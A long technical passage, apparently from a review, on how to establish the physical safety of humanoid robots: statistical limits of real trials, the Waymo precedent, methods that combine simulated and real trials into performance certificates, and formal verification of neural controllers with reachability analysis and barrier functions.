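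The usual way to turn such comparisons into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, which RoboArena extends to allow for the difficulty of tasks. It gives each policy a score θ, and the probability that evaluators prefer policy A to policy B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(θ_B − θ_A))

The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves them unchanged. The ranking would therefore look the same whether all seven policies were safe or all were dangerous. When two policies had made equal progress, evaluators also tended to prefer the one that moved faster or more confidently, although the slower one might be safer near people.

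Before Atreya and colleagues send a new policy to the network, a trained evaluator runs it and steps in if it is about to damage the robot. These checks protect the hardware, but the project doesn't record harm to people. Neither project has tested a humanoid. Zhou and colleagues note that a robot that moves around a room would be harder to reset, score and keep safe.

Combining simulated trials with real ones can reduce the number of real trials needed, and it saved Badithela and colleagues 20 to 25% of theirs. That saving helps when estimating an average, but it makes little difference when the real-world record is thousands of times too short.

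### The precedent of driverless cars

Developers of driverless cars faced the same statistical problem earlier. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, started from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Showing a modest improvement over human drivers would take billions of miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale.

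By June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly that distance. But its safety comparison includes injuries as well as deaths, so differences show up after far fewer miles. The company estimates that human drivers on comparable roads have 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, about 20 times the national death rate. Waymo's rate was 0.01, which is 95% lower, or about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo also had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had.

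To estimate the crash rate for human drivers, researchers combined police crash records with miles driven in the same cities, left out freeways, and gave more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. For crashes with any reported injury, they also added an allowance for the 32% of injury crashes that never reach the police. The more severe category has no such correction, which if anything makes human drivers look safer than they are. Waymo says that no perfect comparison exists. But with a reduction of 95%, the human estimate could be well off and Waymo's rate would still be lower, and reporting differences seem unlikely to explain most of the reduction.

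The benefit varies by type of crash. Injury crashes at intersections fell by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%. The record also covers only urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, a limit that analysts have pointed out (Quartz, 2026).

Waymo's total combines miles driven with many software versions. An earlier Waymo paper, covering 56.7 million miles, found reductions in injuries of 92% for pedestrians and 82% each for cyclists and motorcyclists. At 271.3 million miles, the reductions were 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists. The similar results suggest that updates have not, on the whole, made the cars less safe, but they can't rule out that the next update will. Waymo describes the crash data as a retrospective check and uses a separate safety case to decide whether the cars are ready.

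### Why humanoids cannot simply copy the method

Waymo could make this comparison because driving, unlike the work of humanoid robots, has a standard measure of exposure, the mile, and millions of people who do the same job on the same streets.

Operating hours are a worse measure of a humanoid's exposure to people than miles are of a car's. A mile in city traffic nearly always takes a car past other people, but a humanoid can work for days without meeting anyone. Suppose a warehouse fleet works 3 million hours and encounters a person once every 50 hours, for a total of 60,000 encounters. A hospital fleet works only 100,000 hours but has ten encounters an hour, for a total of a million. The hospital fleet has had many more chances to hurt someone, although counting hours would make the warehouse fleet's evidence look far stronger. Encounters within arm's reach would be a better unit, provided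 that manufacturers agreed on how to count them.

Finding a human baseline is even harder. A warehouse worker who carries boxes mostly risks their own back. A robot that replaces the worker removes that risk but adds a new one for everybody nearby, so it isn't obvious whether to compare the robot with the worker, a forklift or a caged robot arm. In homes, no register records how often someone making a bed injures another person. Waymo's figures also depend on a federal order that requires operators to report crashes, so a humanoid fleet would need its own reporting rules before outsiders could check a similar claim.

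*Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026) reports an estimate by Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit that humanoids are about a decade behind driverless cars in the infrastructure for learning from failures and unexpected events. iMerit sells data services to robot makers, so Cass may have an interest in saying this, but the estimate is consistent with the 1,250 hours at BMW.

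Humanoid makers could adopt part of Waymo's approach by counting an event that is more common than the worst one, such as a fall. A fleet of 1,000 robots that each fell once every 1,000 hours would record about 100 falls in under two weeks, enough to estimate the fall rate to within about 10%. To turn this into an injury rate, engineers also need to know how often a falling robot hits someone. If one in 1,000 falls hits a person, that is about one hit per million robot-hours, but the 100 recorded falls would most likely include no hits.

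## Can simulated and real trials be combined into one guarantee?

Real trials are reliable but scarce. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) calculates that it takes about 356 real trials per policy to tell a 60% success rate from a 70% one, and most robotics studies run a tenth of that or less. Several research groups have therefore developed ways to draw stronger conclusions from a small number of real trials by using simulated ones, which are plentiful but may be wrong.

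Most of these methods produce a performance certificate, an interval that contains a robot's true average performance with a stated probability. An example is "a success rate between 61% and 77%, with 95% confidence". The 95% means that if engineers repeated the test campaign many times, at least 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true average. Real trials alone can produce a certificate, so adding simulation is worthwhile only if it narrows the interval and the 95% still holds.

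### Correcting the simulator with paired trials

Badithela and colleagues call their method SureSim. For the box-moving robot, it would work like this:

1. Draw a large random sample of the situations the robot will face. Each might consist of a shove, a type of floor, a box and a sensor delay.
2. Build a simulated copy of each situation and run the policy in all of them.
3. Pick a few of the situations at random and run the real robot in those.
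4. For each real trial, subtract the simulated score from the real one. The average difference is an estimate of the simulator's bias.
5. Add this average difference to the average simulated score over all the situations.

With n paired situations and N that are only simulated, the estimate is

μ̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ (Yᵢ − fᵢ) + (1/(n + N)) Σⱼ fⱼ

where Y is a real score and f a simulated one. The first sum covers the pairs and the second covers all situations.

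Suppose the real robot stays upright after 70% of the shoves in its trials. The simulated robot stays upright after 80% of the same shoves, and after 78% of all simulated shoves. The simulator is 10 percentage points too optimistic on the shared shoves, so the corrected estimate is 78 − 10 = 68%. This is below the 70% in the real trials because the shoves picked for those trials were apparently slightly easier than average.

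Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference. Astronomers can use it to classify galaxies by having people label a few images and a computer label the rest. The correction removes the simulator's average error, however large, so a simulator whose results were always exactly 40 points too optimistic would do no harm. If the simulator's errors vary unpredictably, the correction becomes uncertain.

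### How closely real and simulated outcomes must agree

The uncertainty of the correction depends on the variance of the difference between real and simulated scores, which *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives as

Var(Y − f) = σ_Y² + σ_f² − 2ρσ_Yσ_f

Here σ_Y² and σ_f² are the variances of the real and simulated scores, and ρ is their correlation. With enough simulations, the sampling error of the simulated average becomes negligible, and SureSim reduces the uncertainty only if this variance is smaller than σ_Y². That requires

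ρ > σ_f / (2σ_Y)

When each trial either succeeds or fails, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. That gives 0.21 for the real shoves and 0.16 for the simulated ones, so the correlation must exceed 0.4 / (2 × 0.458), or about 0.44.

It may be easier to think in terms of disagreements, which are shoves that make only one of the two robots fall. The last column shows how many real trials, combined with simulation, give the same precision as 100 real trials alone.

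| Disagreements per 100 shoves | Correlation | Variance of the difference | Real trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (the fewest possible with these rates) | 0.76 | 0.09 | 43 |
| 16 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 71 |
| 22 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 100 |
| 38 (no better than chance) | 0 | 0.37 | 176 |

A simulator with no predictive value therefore makes the estimate worse than it would be without any simulation.

### What SureSim saved in practice

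Badithela and colleagues applied SureSim to the pick-up tests described earlier. Their single-task policy was a diffusion policy, a network that starts with random movements and refines them step by step. They trained it on 200 demonstrations of putting a tomato on a plate and tested it on other objects. Each object's score was the average of five real attempts, with partial credit for a successful grasp. Using the scores of 60 objects and up to 700 additional simulated ones, SureSim reduced the average width of a 90% certificate from 0.187 to 0.16. It needed just over 25% fewer real trials than it would have taken to reach the same width without simulation.

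The variance of the difference was about half that of the real scores. In a very large sample, that would save nearly half of the real trials. The actual saving was smaller, probably because a certificate valid for small samples has to allow for extreme results that haven't occurred yet.

The second policy was Physical Intelligence's vision-language-action model π0, which the researchers trained further on seven objects. Its real and simulated scores were less closely correlated, and SureSim reduced the number of real trials needed by just over 20%. About 500 additional simulations gave nearly all the benefit. Even 50,000 would not have made the interval arbitrarily narrow, because the correction still depended on 60 real results.

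When the researchers left out π0's most difficult starting position, the correlation between simulated and real scores vanished and SureSim no longer helped. The real scores then averaged 0.98 out of 1 with a variance of 0.014, while their difference from the simulated scores had a variance of 0.029.

SureSim's guarantee also requires the paired and additional situations to come from the same distribution. The researchers had no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models, so they took over 2,100 additional objects from an existing simulation library and assumed these were similar enough. In the main π0 test, the additional objects had an average simulated score of 0.77, compared with 0.82 for the copies of real objects. If the additional objects scored lower only because they were harder to handle, the corrected estimate is nearly 0.05 too low, and the certificate does not account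 for this error.

Building a simulated copy of every real scene takes a lot of work. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) makes the same kind of correction but reconstructs its scenes from photographs, using 3D Gaussian splatting.

### Control variates and X4Val

SureSim always applies the full correction. The older method of control variates first multiplies the simulated scores by a factor β, which depends on how informative they are:

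μ̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ (Yᵢ − βfᵢ) + (1/k) Σⱼ βfⱼ

The second sum covers k additional simulations. If β is 0, the simulations don't affect the estimate. With the best β and unlimited simulations, the variance falls to 1 − ρ² times its original value, as *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) sets out. At a correlation ρ of 0.44, where SureSim only breaks even in the example, control variates would reduce the variance by 19%.

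In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the method to estimate how close a self-driving car comes to other vehicles at intersections. They had 138 real events with reconstructed simulations, plus 781 additional simulations. The correlation was above 0.9, and the variance fell by 82.9%. They calculate that they would have needed 807 real events to reach the same precision without simulation.

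The results were much worse for a four-legged robot following speed commands. Real and simulated errors had a correlation of only 0.07 over 200 pairs, and the variance fell by 0.3%. The researchers then trained a small model to predict the real error from the simulated one and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but training took 50 of the pairs, and the variance ended up only about 6% below its original value. A humanoid's balance is probably closer to this case than to a car at an intersection.

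Engineers also have to estimate β, and in small samples a poor estimate can add more error than the simulator removes. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show that for normally distributed data, a version of prediction-powered inference with a factor like β helps only if the correlation is at least 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of real trials. This minimum is 0.13 for 60 real trials and 0.07 for 200, which is almost exactly the correlation in the test of the four-legged robot.

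The certificate can also be wrong. Badithela and colleagues tested control variates on artificial data with a known true average. In some settings, the intervals contained that average less often than they should have, and adding simulated data made this worse. The method estimates uncertainty from the same few pairs of real and simulated trials, and that estimate can be too low.

Simulated and real trials cannot always be paired. For example, engineers may not be able to measure exactly where two blocks lie before a robot arm stacks them. For such cases, Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *X4Val*, trained a network to predict from a photo of the starting scene whether an attempt would succeed. They trained it first on 5,000 simulated attempts by a different policy, then on 100 real ones. They also took 200 photos of real starting scenes without running the robot. The average prediction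 for these photos replaces the simulated average, and the real attempts correct it. To avoid biasing the correction, the network never predicts an attempt it was trained on. The resulting estimate had lower variance than one based on the 100 real attempts alone.

X4Val can also use tests of earlier software versions, which would be useful for a robot updated every week. In a driving experiment, results from five earlier versions helped reduce the variance for the newest one by 38.4%, but the "real" results in that experiment came from a more detailed simulation. X4Val's certificates are also guaranteed only for large samples, and manufacturers that need help from simulation usually have small ones.

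### Assuming a limit on the gap

Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, use no real trials at all. They calculate an upper bound from simulations, then allow for a sim-to-real gap of up to α:

q_real ≤ q_sim + α

where q is the probability of failure. Suppose the box-mover survives 100,000 simulated bumps without a fall. By the rule of three, its simulated fall rate is at most 3 in 100,000, with 95% confidence. If the engineers assume that the real rate is at most 1 in 1,000 higher, the bound becomes 103 in 100,000, and nearly all of that comes from their assumption. The authors concede that specifying α precisely "may be challenging".

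Unlike the other methods, this one covers bad outcomes as well as averages. Suppose engineers want a force that the impact will not exceed in 99% of falls. If the simulation matches reality, they can simulate 299 falls and be 95% confident that the largest force among them is such a limit. If the share of falls below any given force may be up to half a percentage point lower in reality than in simulation, they need 598 simulated falls. If the gap may be a full percentage point, no number of simulated falls is enough, because the real robot could exceed the limit in 1% of falls even if the simulated one never did.

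Vincent and colleagues also warn against choosing the policy with the best certificate and reporting that certificate without adjusting it for the selection. If a developer tests 20 equally good versions at 95% confidence and reports the lowest failure bound, the chance that this bound is correct can fall to 0.95²⁰, or 36%. To keep 95% confidence overall, each of the 20 bounds would need about 99.7% confidence. The same problem arises with any certificate described here if a company tests many versions and publishes only the best result.

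### Betting on the next real trial

The method that Chen and Weng published in August 2026 needs neither pairs nor an assumed gap. It treats each possible value μ of the robot's true success rate as a claim to bet against, and gives each one its own account containing 1 unit of imaginary money. Before every real trial, the algorithm places a stake λ in each account. After the trial, it updates the account's wealth M:

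Mₜ(μ) = Mₜ₋₁(μ) · [1 + λₜ(μ)(yₜ − μ)]

Here yₜ is the real outcome, for example 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A positive stake is a bet that the robot does better than μ, and a negative stake is a bet that it does worse. When the account for a value of μ reaches 20 units, the algorithm rules out that value. The remaining values form the 95% certificate.

Simulators only help to set the stakes. Each one supplies a predicted average and a variance. The algorithm combines these into a weighted average m and variance v, and stakes

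λₜ(μ) = κ(mₜ − μ) / [vₜ + (mₜ − μ)²]

where κ is a number up to 1 that controls how boldly it bets. A cap on the stake prevents an account from falling to zero. After each trial, the simulators whose predictions fitted the outcome best gain weight.

Suppose the simulators predict 80% success with a variance of 0.16, and κ is 1. The algorithm stakes 0.3/0.25 = 1.2 against the claim that the true rate is 50%. A success multiplies the account by 1.6, and a failure multiplies it by 0.4. If the real robot succeeds 80% of the time and the stake stays the same, the account typically grows by about 21% per trial and reaches 20 units after about 16 trials.

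If the true rate is 50%, the factors 1.6 and 0.4 are equally likely and average 1, so the bet is fair. The same holds for any stake the algorithm sets before the outcome is known, because yₜ − μ averages zero when μ is the true rate. By Ville's inequality, if an account starts with 1 unit, changes only through fair bets and never goes negative, its chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The true rate therefore stays in the certificate with at least 95% probability, however bad the simulators are.

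Poor simulators make the certificate wider. If they predicted 20% success for a robot that succeeds 80% of the time, the algorithm would test the claim of a 50% success rate by betting that the true rate is lower. Those bets would lose money, and the false value of 50% would stay in the certificate for longer.

Because the inequality covers the whole series of trials, engineers can check the certificate after each trial and stop once it is narrow enough. With a conventional interval designed for a fixed number of trials, stopping when the result looks good invalidates the stated confidence level.

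In *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (April 2026), Mahboob, Chen and Weng used bets to weight real trials and argued that a simulator can be "wrong but informative". Their method gave a single estimate without an interval. In *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (June 2026), Chen and Weng combined the bets with intervals that remain valid at any stopping time.

### How much narrower the betting certificates were

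In the August paper, Chen and Weng tested the method on artificial data and three real robots. A Unitree G1 humanoid followed joystick commands while cameras measured its speed errors. A pendulum swung a 500-gram steel ball into a standing four-legged robot. The third test used published recordings of a wheeled robot arm searching for small targets.

The betting certificates were 51.6% narrower on average than those of the nine methods in the main comparison. With 30 or fewer real samples, they were 32.26% narrower, and with 10 or fewer, only 10%. The width of an interval usually shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so a 51.6% reduction would otherwise take roughly four times as many trials.

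The comparison of nine methods leaves out SureSim, which could run only in the humanoid test because only that test had paired simulations. For the four-legged robot and the wheeled arm, the "simulators" were artificial probability distributions that modelled neither robot. One collection contained 756 of them. The method evidently benefits from having many guesses, even if none of them involves any physics. This helps a manufacturer without a good simulator, but it also means that a narrow certificate is not evidence that the simulator is accurate.

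In the humanoid test, Chen and Weng also tried three versions of a simulated G1 with different physical settings, such as joint damping. The three versions did about as well as much larger collections of artificial distributions, and narrowed the certificate faster in the early trials. The test measured how accurately the robot followed commands, not how often it fell.

### Averages, fixed conditions and rare falls

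A certified average can still allow the extreme outcomes that matter most for safety. If the box-mover's arm touches people with an average force of 5 newtons, it might press with 5 newtons every time, or it might barely touch 199 people and hit the next with 1,000 newtons. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in both their papers and leave measures of extreme outcomes to future work.

Like any record of real trials, a certificate also applies only to the policy and conditions tested. If engineers retrained the policy halfway through the tests, the certificate would apply to a mixture of the old and new policies. These methods generally assume that trials are independent, but real robot trials seldom are.

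Rare harm is the most serious problem. Suppose engineers use the betting method to estimate how often the robot falls, with y = 1 for a fall and 0 otherwise. When the robot stays upright, even the boldest permitted bet multiplies the account for a fall rate μ by at most 1/(1 − μ). After n trials without a fall, the account therefore holds at most

1 / (1 − μ)ⁿ

It can reach 20 units only once (1 − μ)ⁿ drops to 0.05, which takes about 3/μ trials, as in the rule of three. Even with a perfect simulator, ruling out a fall rate of one in a million would take about 3 million real trials without a fall.

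SureSim can't avoid this either, nor can any method that remains valid however poor the simulator is. A robot with a weakness that the simulator misses can easily get through a few hundred real bumps without a fall, so a method that treated that as proof of a very low fall rate would be wrong far more often than 5% of the time. Vincent and colleagues' method can support a lower fall rate, but only if someone can justify assuming a very small gap between simulation and reality. To support a rate of one in a million, the assumed gap would have to be below one in a million.

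Certificates are more useful for dangerous conditions that engineers already know about. The box-mover falls when a hard shove, a wet floor and a sensor delay coincide, which happens in about 1 in 100,000 bumps. Suppose its maker improves the balance controller, then tests the robot in a harness under that combination 100 times, which takes about 17 hours. If the robot falls 30 times, a 95% certificate based on these real trials alone limits its fall rate in such conditions to about 40%. The robot would then fall this way at most about once in 250,000 bumps, as long as the warehouse measurements of shoves, floors and delays are right.

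## What can be proved mathematically about a learned controller?

Ruling out a fall rate of one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a fall, because each trial covers only one set of conditions. A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many conditions, such as every shove up to a certain strength. But the proof applies to equations that model the robot, and someone still has to show that those equations describe the real robot.

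### What a proof needs

Formal verification means proving that an existing program satisfies a precisely written specification, as Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, explain. Suppose the box-mover is reaching towards a worker, and its makers want to prove that its hand stays at least 20 cm away. In signal temporal logic, a notation for requirements on quantities that change over time, this is

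□[0,10] (d ≥ 0.2)

where d is the distance in metres and □[0,10] means "at every moment from 0 to 10 seconds". A proof needs four things:

- **A model of the robot.** Every tenth of a second, the distance shrinks by 0.1 times the hand's speed v.
- **A bound on disturbances.** The worker's swaying and errors in the hand's movement change the distance by at most 1 cm per step.
- **A set of unsafe states.** These are all distances below 20 cm.
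- **A description of the controller.** Here it is a network with two neurons, v = ReLU(d) − ReLU(d − 0.5), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The hand moves at 0.5 metres a second when it is more than half a metre away, and slows down in proportion to the distance after that.

Together they give

dₜ₊₁ = dₜ − 0.1 v(dₜ) + wₜ, with |wₜ| ≤ 0.01

### Reachability and bound propagation

Reachability analysis computes every state the robot could be in after each step. If the hand starts between 0.8 and 1 metre away, it is between 0.74 and 0.96 metres away after one step, and between 0.5 and 0.8 after five. After 12 steps, it could be just under 0.19 metres away, so the proof that it stays at least 0.2 metres away fails. This result is correct, because the controller slows the hand but does not stop it at 0.2 metres.

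For larger networks, an exact calculation is usually infeasible. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) instead computes a larger set that is certain to contain every reachable state. If this set contains no unsafe states, the robot cannot reach one. If it contains some, the robot may be able to reach them, or they may be in the set only because of the approximation. The excess carries over from each step to the next, so predictions over many steps tend to become too imprecise to be useful.

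Bound propagation calculates limits on a network's output for a whole range of inputs. The simplest version passes ranges from neuron to neuron. For example, a network might calculate speed from distance by subtracting one neuron's output from another's. For distances from 0 to 1 metre, the first neuron's output lies between 0 and 1 and the second's, which is subtracted, lies between 0 and 0.5, so the method gives a speed between −0.5 and 1. The true range is 0 to 0.5. The estimate is too wide because the method ignores that both neurons receive the same distance.

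Linear bound propagation avoids this by enclosing each neuron's output between two straight lines. The first neuron's output is d, and the second's lies between d − 0.5 and 0.5d. The speed is therefore at most d − (d − 0.5) = 0.5 and at least d − 0.5d = 0.5d, which is never negative. This gives a range of 0 to 0.5, which is exact.

The verifier α,β-CROWN checks whether a whole network satisfies a given property. It first searches for a counterexample, then tries to prove the property by calculating linear bounds in a single pass. If neither works, it splits the input range in two and calculates bounds for each half, then splits again where necessary. This method is called branch and bound, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once. The verifier returns "verified", "falsified" or, if time runs out, "unknown".

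Limits on a network's output alone do not make a robot safe. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of automated drug delivery, notes that tools that check a network in isolation cannot establish that the whole control loop stays safe over time. In the robot example, a speed of at most 0.5 metres a second is harmless at a distance of one metre but dangerous at 20 cm.

### Lyapunov functions

A reachability calculation covers a fixed number of steps. To cover all future time, engineers can look for a certificate, a function whose properties guarantee the result. For balance, the usual choice is a Lyapunov function V. It is zero when the robot stands upright and still, and positive in every other state. If x is the current state and x′ the next one, the engineers have to prove that

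V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x)

for every state in which V is below some limit ρ, where κ is a fraction such as 0.1. They also have to show that the next state stays within the range they are checking. V then shrinks by at least 10% per step, and the robot returns to standing. The set of starting states from which it does so is the region of attraction. A shove that leaves the robot inside this region cannot topple it, at least in the model.

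Disturbances counteract this shrinkage. If they add at most ν to V in each step, the robot stays inside the region as long as ν ≤ κρ. For example, with κ = 0.1 and ρ = 50, ν can be at most 5.

The proof depends only on the check, so developers can find V by any method. They often train a second network to serve as V. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), language models write the certificates, and a solver or the proof checker Lean verifies them.

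### Barrier functions and the smallest possible correction

Keeping a hand away from a person requires a different certificate, because the robot doesn't have to return to any particular state. It only has to stay out of the unsafe ones. A control barrier function h is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The condition is that its rate of change satisfies

ḣ ≥ −αh

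where α is a positive constant. Far from the boundary, h may fall quickly. Close to it, h may fall only slowly, and on the boundary it may not fall at all. Even if the robot always uses the full allowance, h(t) = h(0)e^(−αt), which approaches zero but never gets there.

A filter can enforce this condition on any policy. Let the robot's state x change at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the action, such as a set of joint speeds. If the policy requests u_ref, the filter solves

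minimise ‖u − u_ref‖² subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −αh(x)

The left side of the condition is ḣ written out, where ∇h(x) is how h changes with each part of the state. The solution is the permitted action closest to the requested one, so a request that already meets the condition passes through unchanged. This problem is a quadratic program, which computers can solve very quickly.

For the hand and a worker standing still, h = d − 0.2 and ḣ = −v. The condition becomes v ≤ αh. With α = 2 per second and a policy that always requests 1 metre a second, the filter gives these results:

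| Distance to the worker | h | Highest permitted speed | Speed after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 m | 1.0 | 2.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 0.7 m | 0.5 | 1.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 0.45 m | 0.25 | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.3 m | 0.1 | 0.2 m/s | 0.2 m/s |
| 0.2 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the worker walks towards the hand at 0.5 metres a second, the condition becomes v ≤ 2h − 0.5. At 45 cm the hand has to stop, and at 30 cm it has to retreat at 0.3 metres a second. An arm that cannot retreat faster than 0.3 metres a second has no permitted action closer than 30 cm, so this h is not a valid barrier function for it. Li and colleagues' verifier can check for this problem in advance by testing whether every state in the safe set has at least one permitted action within the robot's limits.

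A second obstacle can cause the same problem. Suppose the hand is 30 cm from the approaching worker, and a shelf is 30 cm behind the hand. The worker's condition requires the hand to retreat at at least 0.3 metres a second, but the shelf's condition allows at most 0.2. No speed satisfies both, so the filter has no solution.

### The size of verified controllers

The annual competition for verification tools gives a good picture of what current tools can prove. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The control problems among them are small. One asks for a proof that a drone moving in a vertical plane is stable, with six inputs and a network of 275 parameters. Another set covers nine control tasks with two to six state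 variables and networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. Figure's balance layer has 10 million parameters, at least 2,500 times as many as any of these networks.

Other recent results are of similar size. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) applies reachability analysis to a drone with six state variables that has to avoid two spheres. The drone's network has two hidden layers of 32 neurons each. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) handles ten state variables, also with two layers of 32. Its certificate shows that flights from different starting points converge. In simulation, some flights left the verified region and the controller brought them back, but the proof does not cover the time they spent outside it.

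Adding state variables makes a controller harder to verify because verifiers split the input range into pieces. Halving the range of each of six variables gives 64 pieces. The Unitree G1 humanoid has 29 joints, each with an angle and a speed, and halving all 58 ranges gives about 290 million billion pieces. Verifiers don't split every range, and they are improving quickly. For some small systems, *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) verified stability up to 10,000 times as fast as an older solver. But adding one variable can double the work, so even a 10,000-fold speedup may allow only about 13 more variables.

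Verifiers are software and can have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a required counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one such error, and the runner-up, Vibecheck, had none. Vibecheck's developers created it in two months with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. The organisers want each tool to eventually output a proof that another program can check.

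### SPARK and other humanoid results

None of these results covers a whole humanoid. The humanoid research mostly uses filters, which need a model of the robot but no description of the policy. The main benchmark, from *SPARK* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025), models the G1's 29 joints as 20 movements, with 17 in the arms and waist and three for a base that glides and turns on the floor. This separates the arms from the walking, so the model cannot show whether the robot falls over when it pulls an arm back.

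In simulation, the robot had to reach a goal within 200 steps without a collision. The table compares three of the five filters. The sublevel safe set method applies the barrier condition only after the robot has crossed the safety margin. The sliding mode method pushes the robot away from whichever obstacle is currently most dangerous.

| Task | Barrier function | Sublevel safe set | Sliding mode |
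|---|---|---|---|
| Whole body, 10 fixed obstacles | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Whole body, 50 fixed obstacles | 93% | 93% | 63% |
| Whole body, 50 moving obstacles | 85% | 85% | 47% |
| Arms only, 50 moving obstacles | 48% | 80% | 95% |

A method with a mathematical guarantee failed in 15% of the hardest whole-body trials and about half of the hardest arm trials. Some trials may have failed only because the robot was too slow. But Sun and colleagues acknowledge that conditions for different obstacles can conflict, and that their filters assume the robot can reach any requested speed immediately. The guarantee therefore applies only when some action meets all the conditions and the robot carries it out.

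*Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters* (Ghosh, Sow and Zhang, 2026) tested safety filters on one SPARK task with increasing numbers of obstacles. With the barrier-function filter, the robot had no collisions with 5 obstacles, but it was in collision for 35 time steps with 15 obstacles and 106 with 30. Some runs repeatedly produced the message "No Solution", but the study did not count how often. The ranking of the methods changed when the filters received noisy or outdated distances. The barrier filter performed fairly well with noise, but the study covers only one task and a few random seeds.

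Sun and colleagues also tested their filters on a real G1, which moved its arms away when a person's hand came too close. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) makes more allowance for model errors. It calculates safe motion with a simple model of the body's geometry, then tests whether safety carries over to the full dynamics of TOCABI, a humanoid with 33 movable joints. Tests on the real robot included balancing on one leg and avoiding obstacles under remote control.

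Input-to-state safety means that a small error in the model causes only a small violation. If the box-mover's hand moves up to 0.1 metres a second faster than the filter commands, then ḣ ≥ −αh − 0.1. With α = 2, a hand that starts in the safe set can come at most 5 cm too close (0.1/2 metres). Engineers can add 5 cm to the margin to allow for this, provided the error never exceeds 0.1 metres a second.

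Two other projects use the same mathematics but do not prove anything about the finished robot. *CBF-RL* (2025) filters a humanoid's actions while it learns to climb stairs, then removes the filter. The policy stayed safe in the reported tests, but nothing enforces the safety condition once the filter is removed. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) trains a network to estimate from camera and lidar data whether a simulated humanoid is in a safe state. This method does not need exact state measurements, but the network's estimate can be wrong.

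### Cameras and billion-parameter models

With camera input, the first difficulty is writing the specification. "The distance is less than 20 cm" is a simple inequality, but no one can define "a person is standing there" as a range of pixel values. Verifiers therefore usually check whether small changes to a particular image alter the network's answer. The largest network in the competition, a photograph classifier with 138 million parameters, is checked this way. The two vision transformers, which use a design common in today's large models, have only about 70,000 parameters each, and the permitted change is 1/255 of the brightness range.

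A benchmark for indoor robots uses camera movements instead. Ladner and colleagues give the example of a camera moving a hundredth of a millimetre. A walking humanoid's head moves much more than that with every step.

One workaround is to connect an image generator to the controller's input. For an aircraft steering itself along a taxiway, the combined network takes the aircraft's position and heading relative to the centre line, plus two numbers that vary the surroundings, so the verifier has to cover four inputs instead of thousands of pixels. But the proof holds only for images the generator can produce, and a real camera may capture things outside that set, such as a puddle or a person.

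A vision-language-action model has billions of parameters and takes instructions in ordinary language. The open problems in network verification listed in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) include scale and the limited range of properties that engineers can express. *LEAP* (2026) observes that, for now, developers can find out whether such a model's action is valid only by running it. Barrier filters avoid the problem by correcting the model's output without analysing the model. They still need the person's position, and if that comes from another neural network, the proof has to assume that the network is right.

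### When the model is wrong

Proofs are easier for developers who start with simulation, because they have already written down the robot's masses, joint limits and motor behaviour, and their balance policies often take joint angles and speeds rather than images as input. However, the verifier α,β-CROWN only handles functions built from a list of supported operations, so engineers would have to express the simulator's foot contact and friction using those operations.

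Developers who train a policy entirely on video can still use the same design files to build a model for a filter. They can also learn the equations of motion from recordings. The drone benchmark with 275 parameters similarly uses a small network trained to approximate the drone's motion. The proof then applies to the approximation, so someone has to measure how far the real drone departs from it.

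The hand example shows what can go wrong. The filter assumes that the hand changes speed instantly. Suppose that with a heavy box the arm can slow down by only 0.8 metres a second every second. The filter starts to brake at a distance of 70 cm, when the hand is moving at 1 metre a second. The hand needs 1²/(2 × 0.8), or about 63 cm, to stop, so it comes to rest 7.5 cm from the worker instead of 20. The proof contains no mathematical error, but it describes an arm with better brakes. Engineers could include the braking distance in the barrier function,

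h = d − 0.2 − v²/(2a)

where a is the deceleration that the arm can achieve. The hand would then start braking at least 82.5 cm away. If someone later loads a heavier box and a falls to 0.6, the new proof is wrong too.

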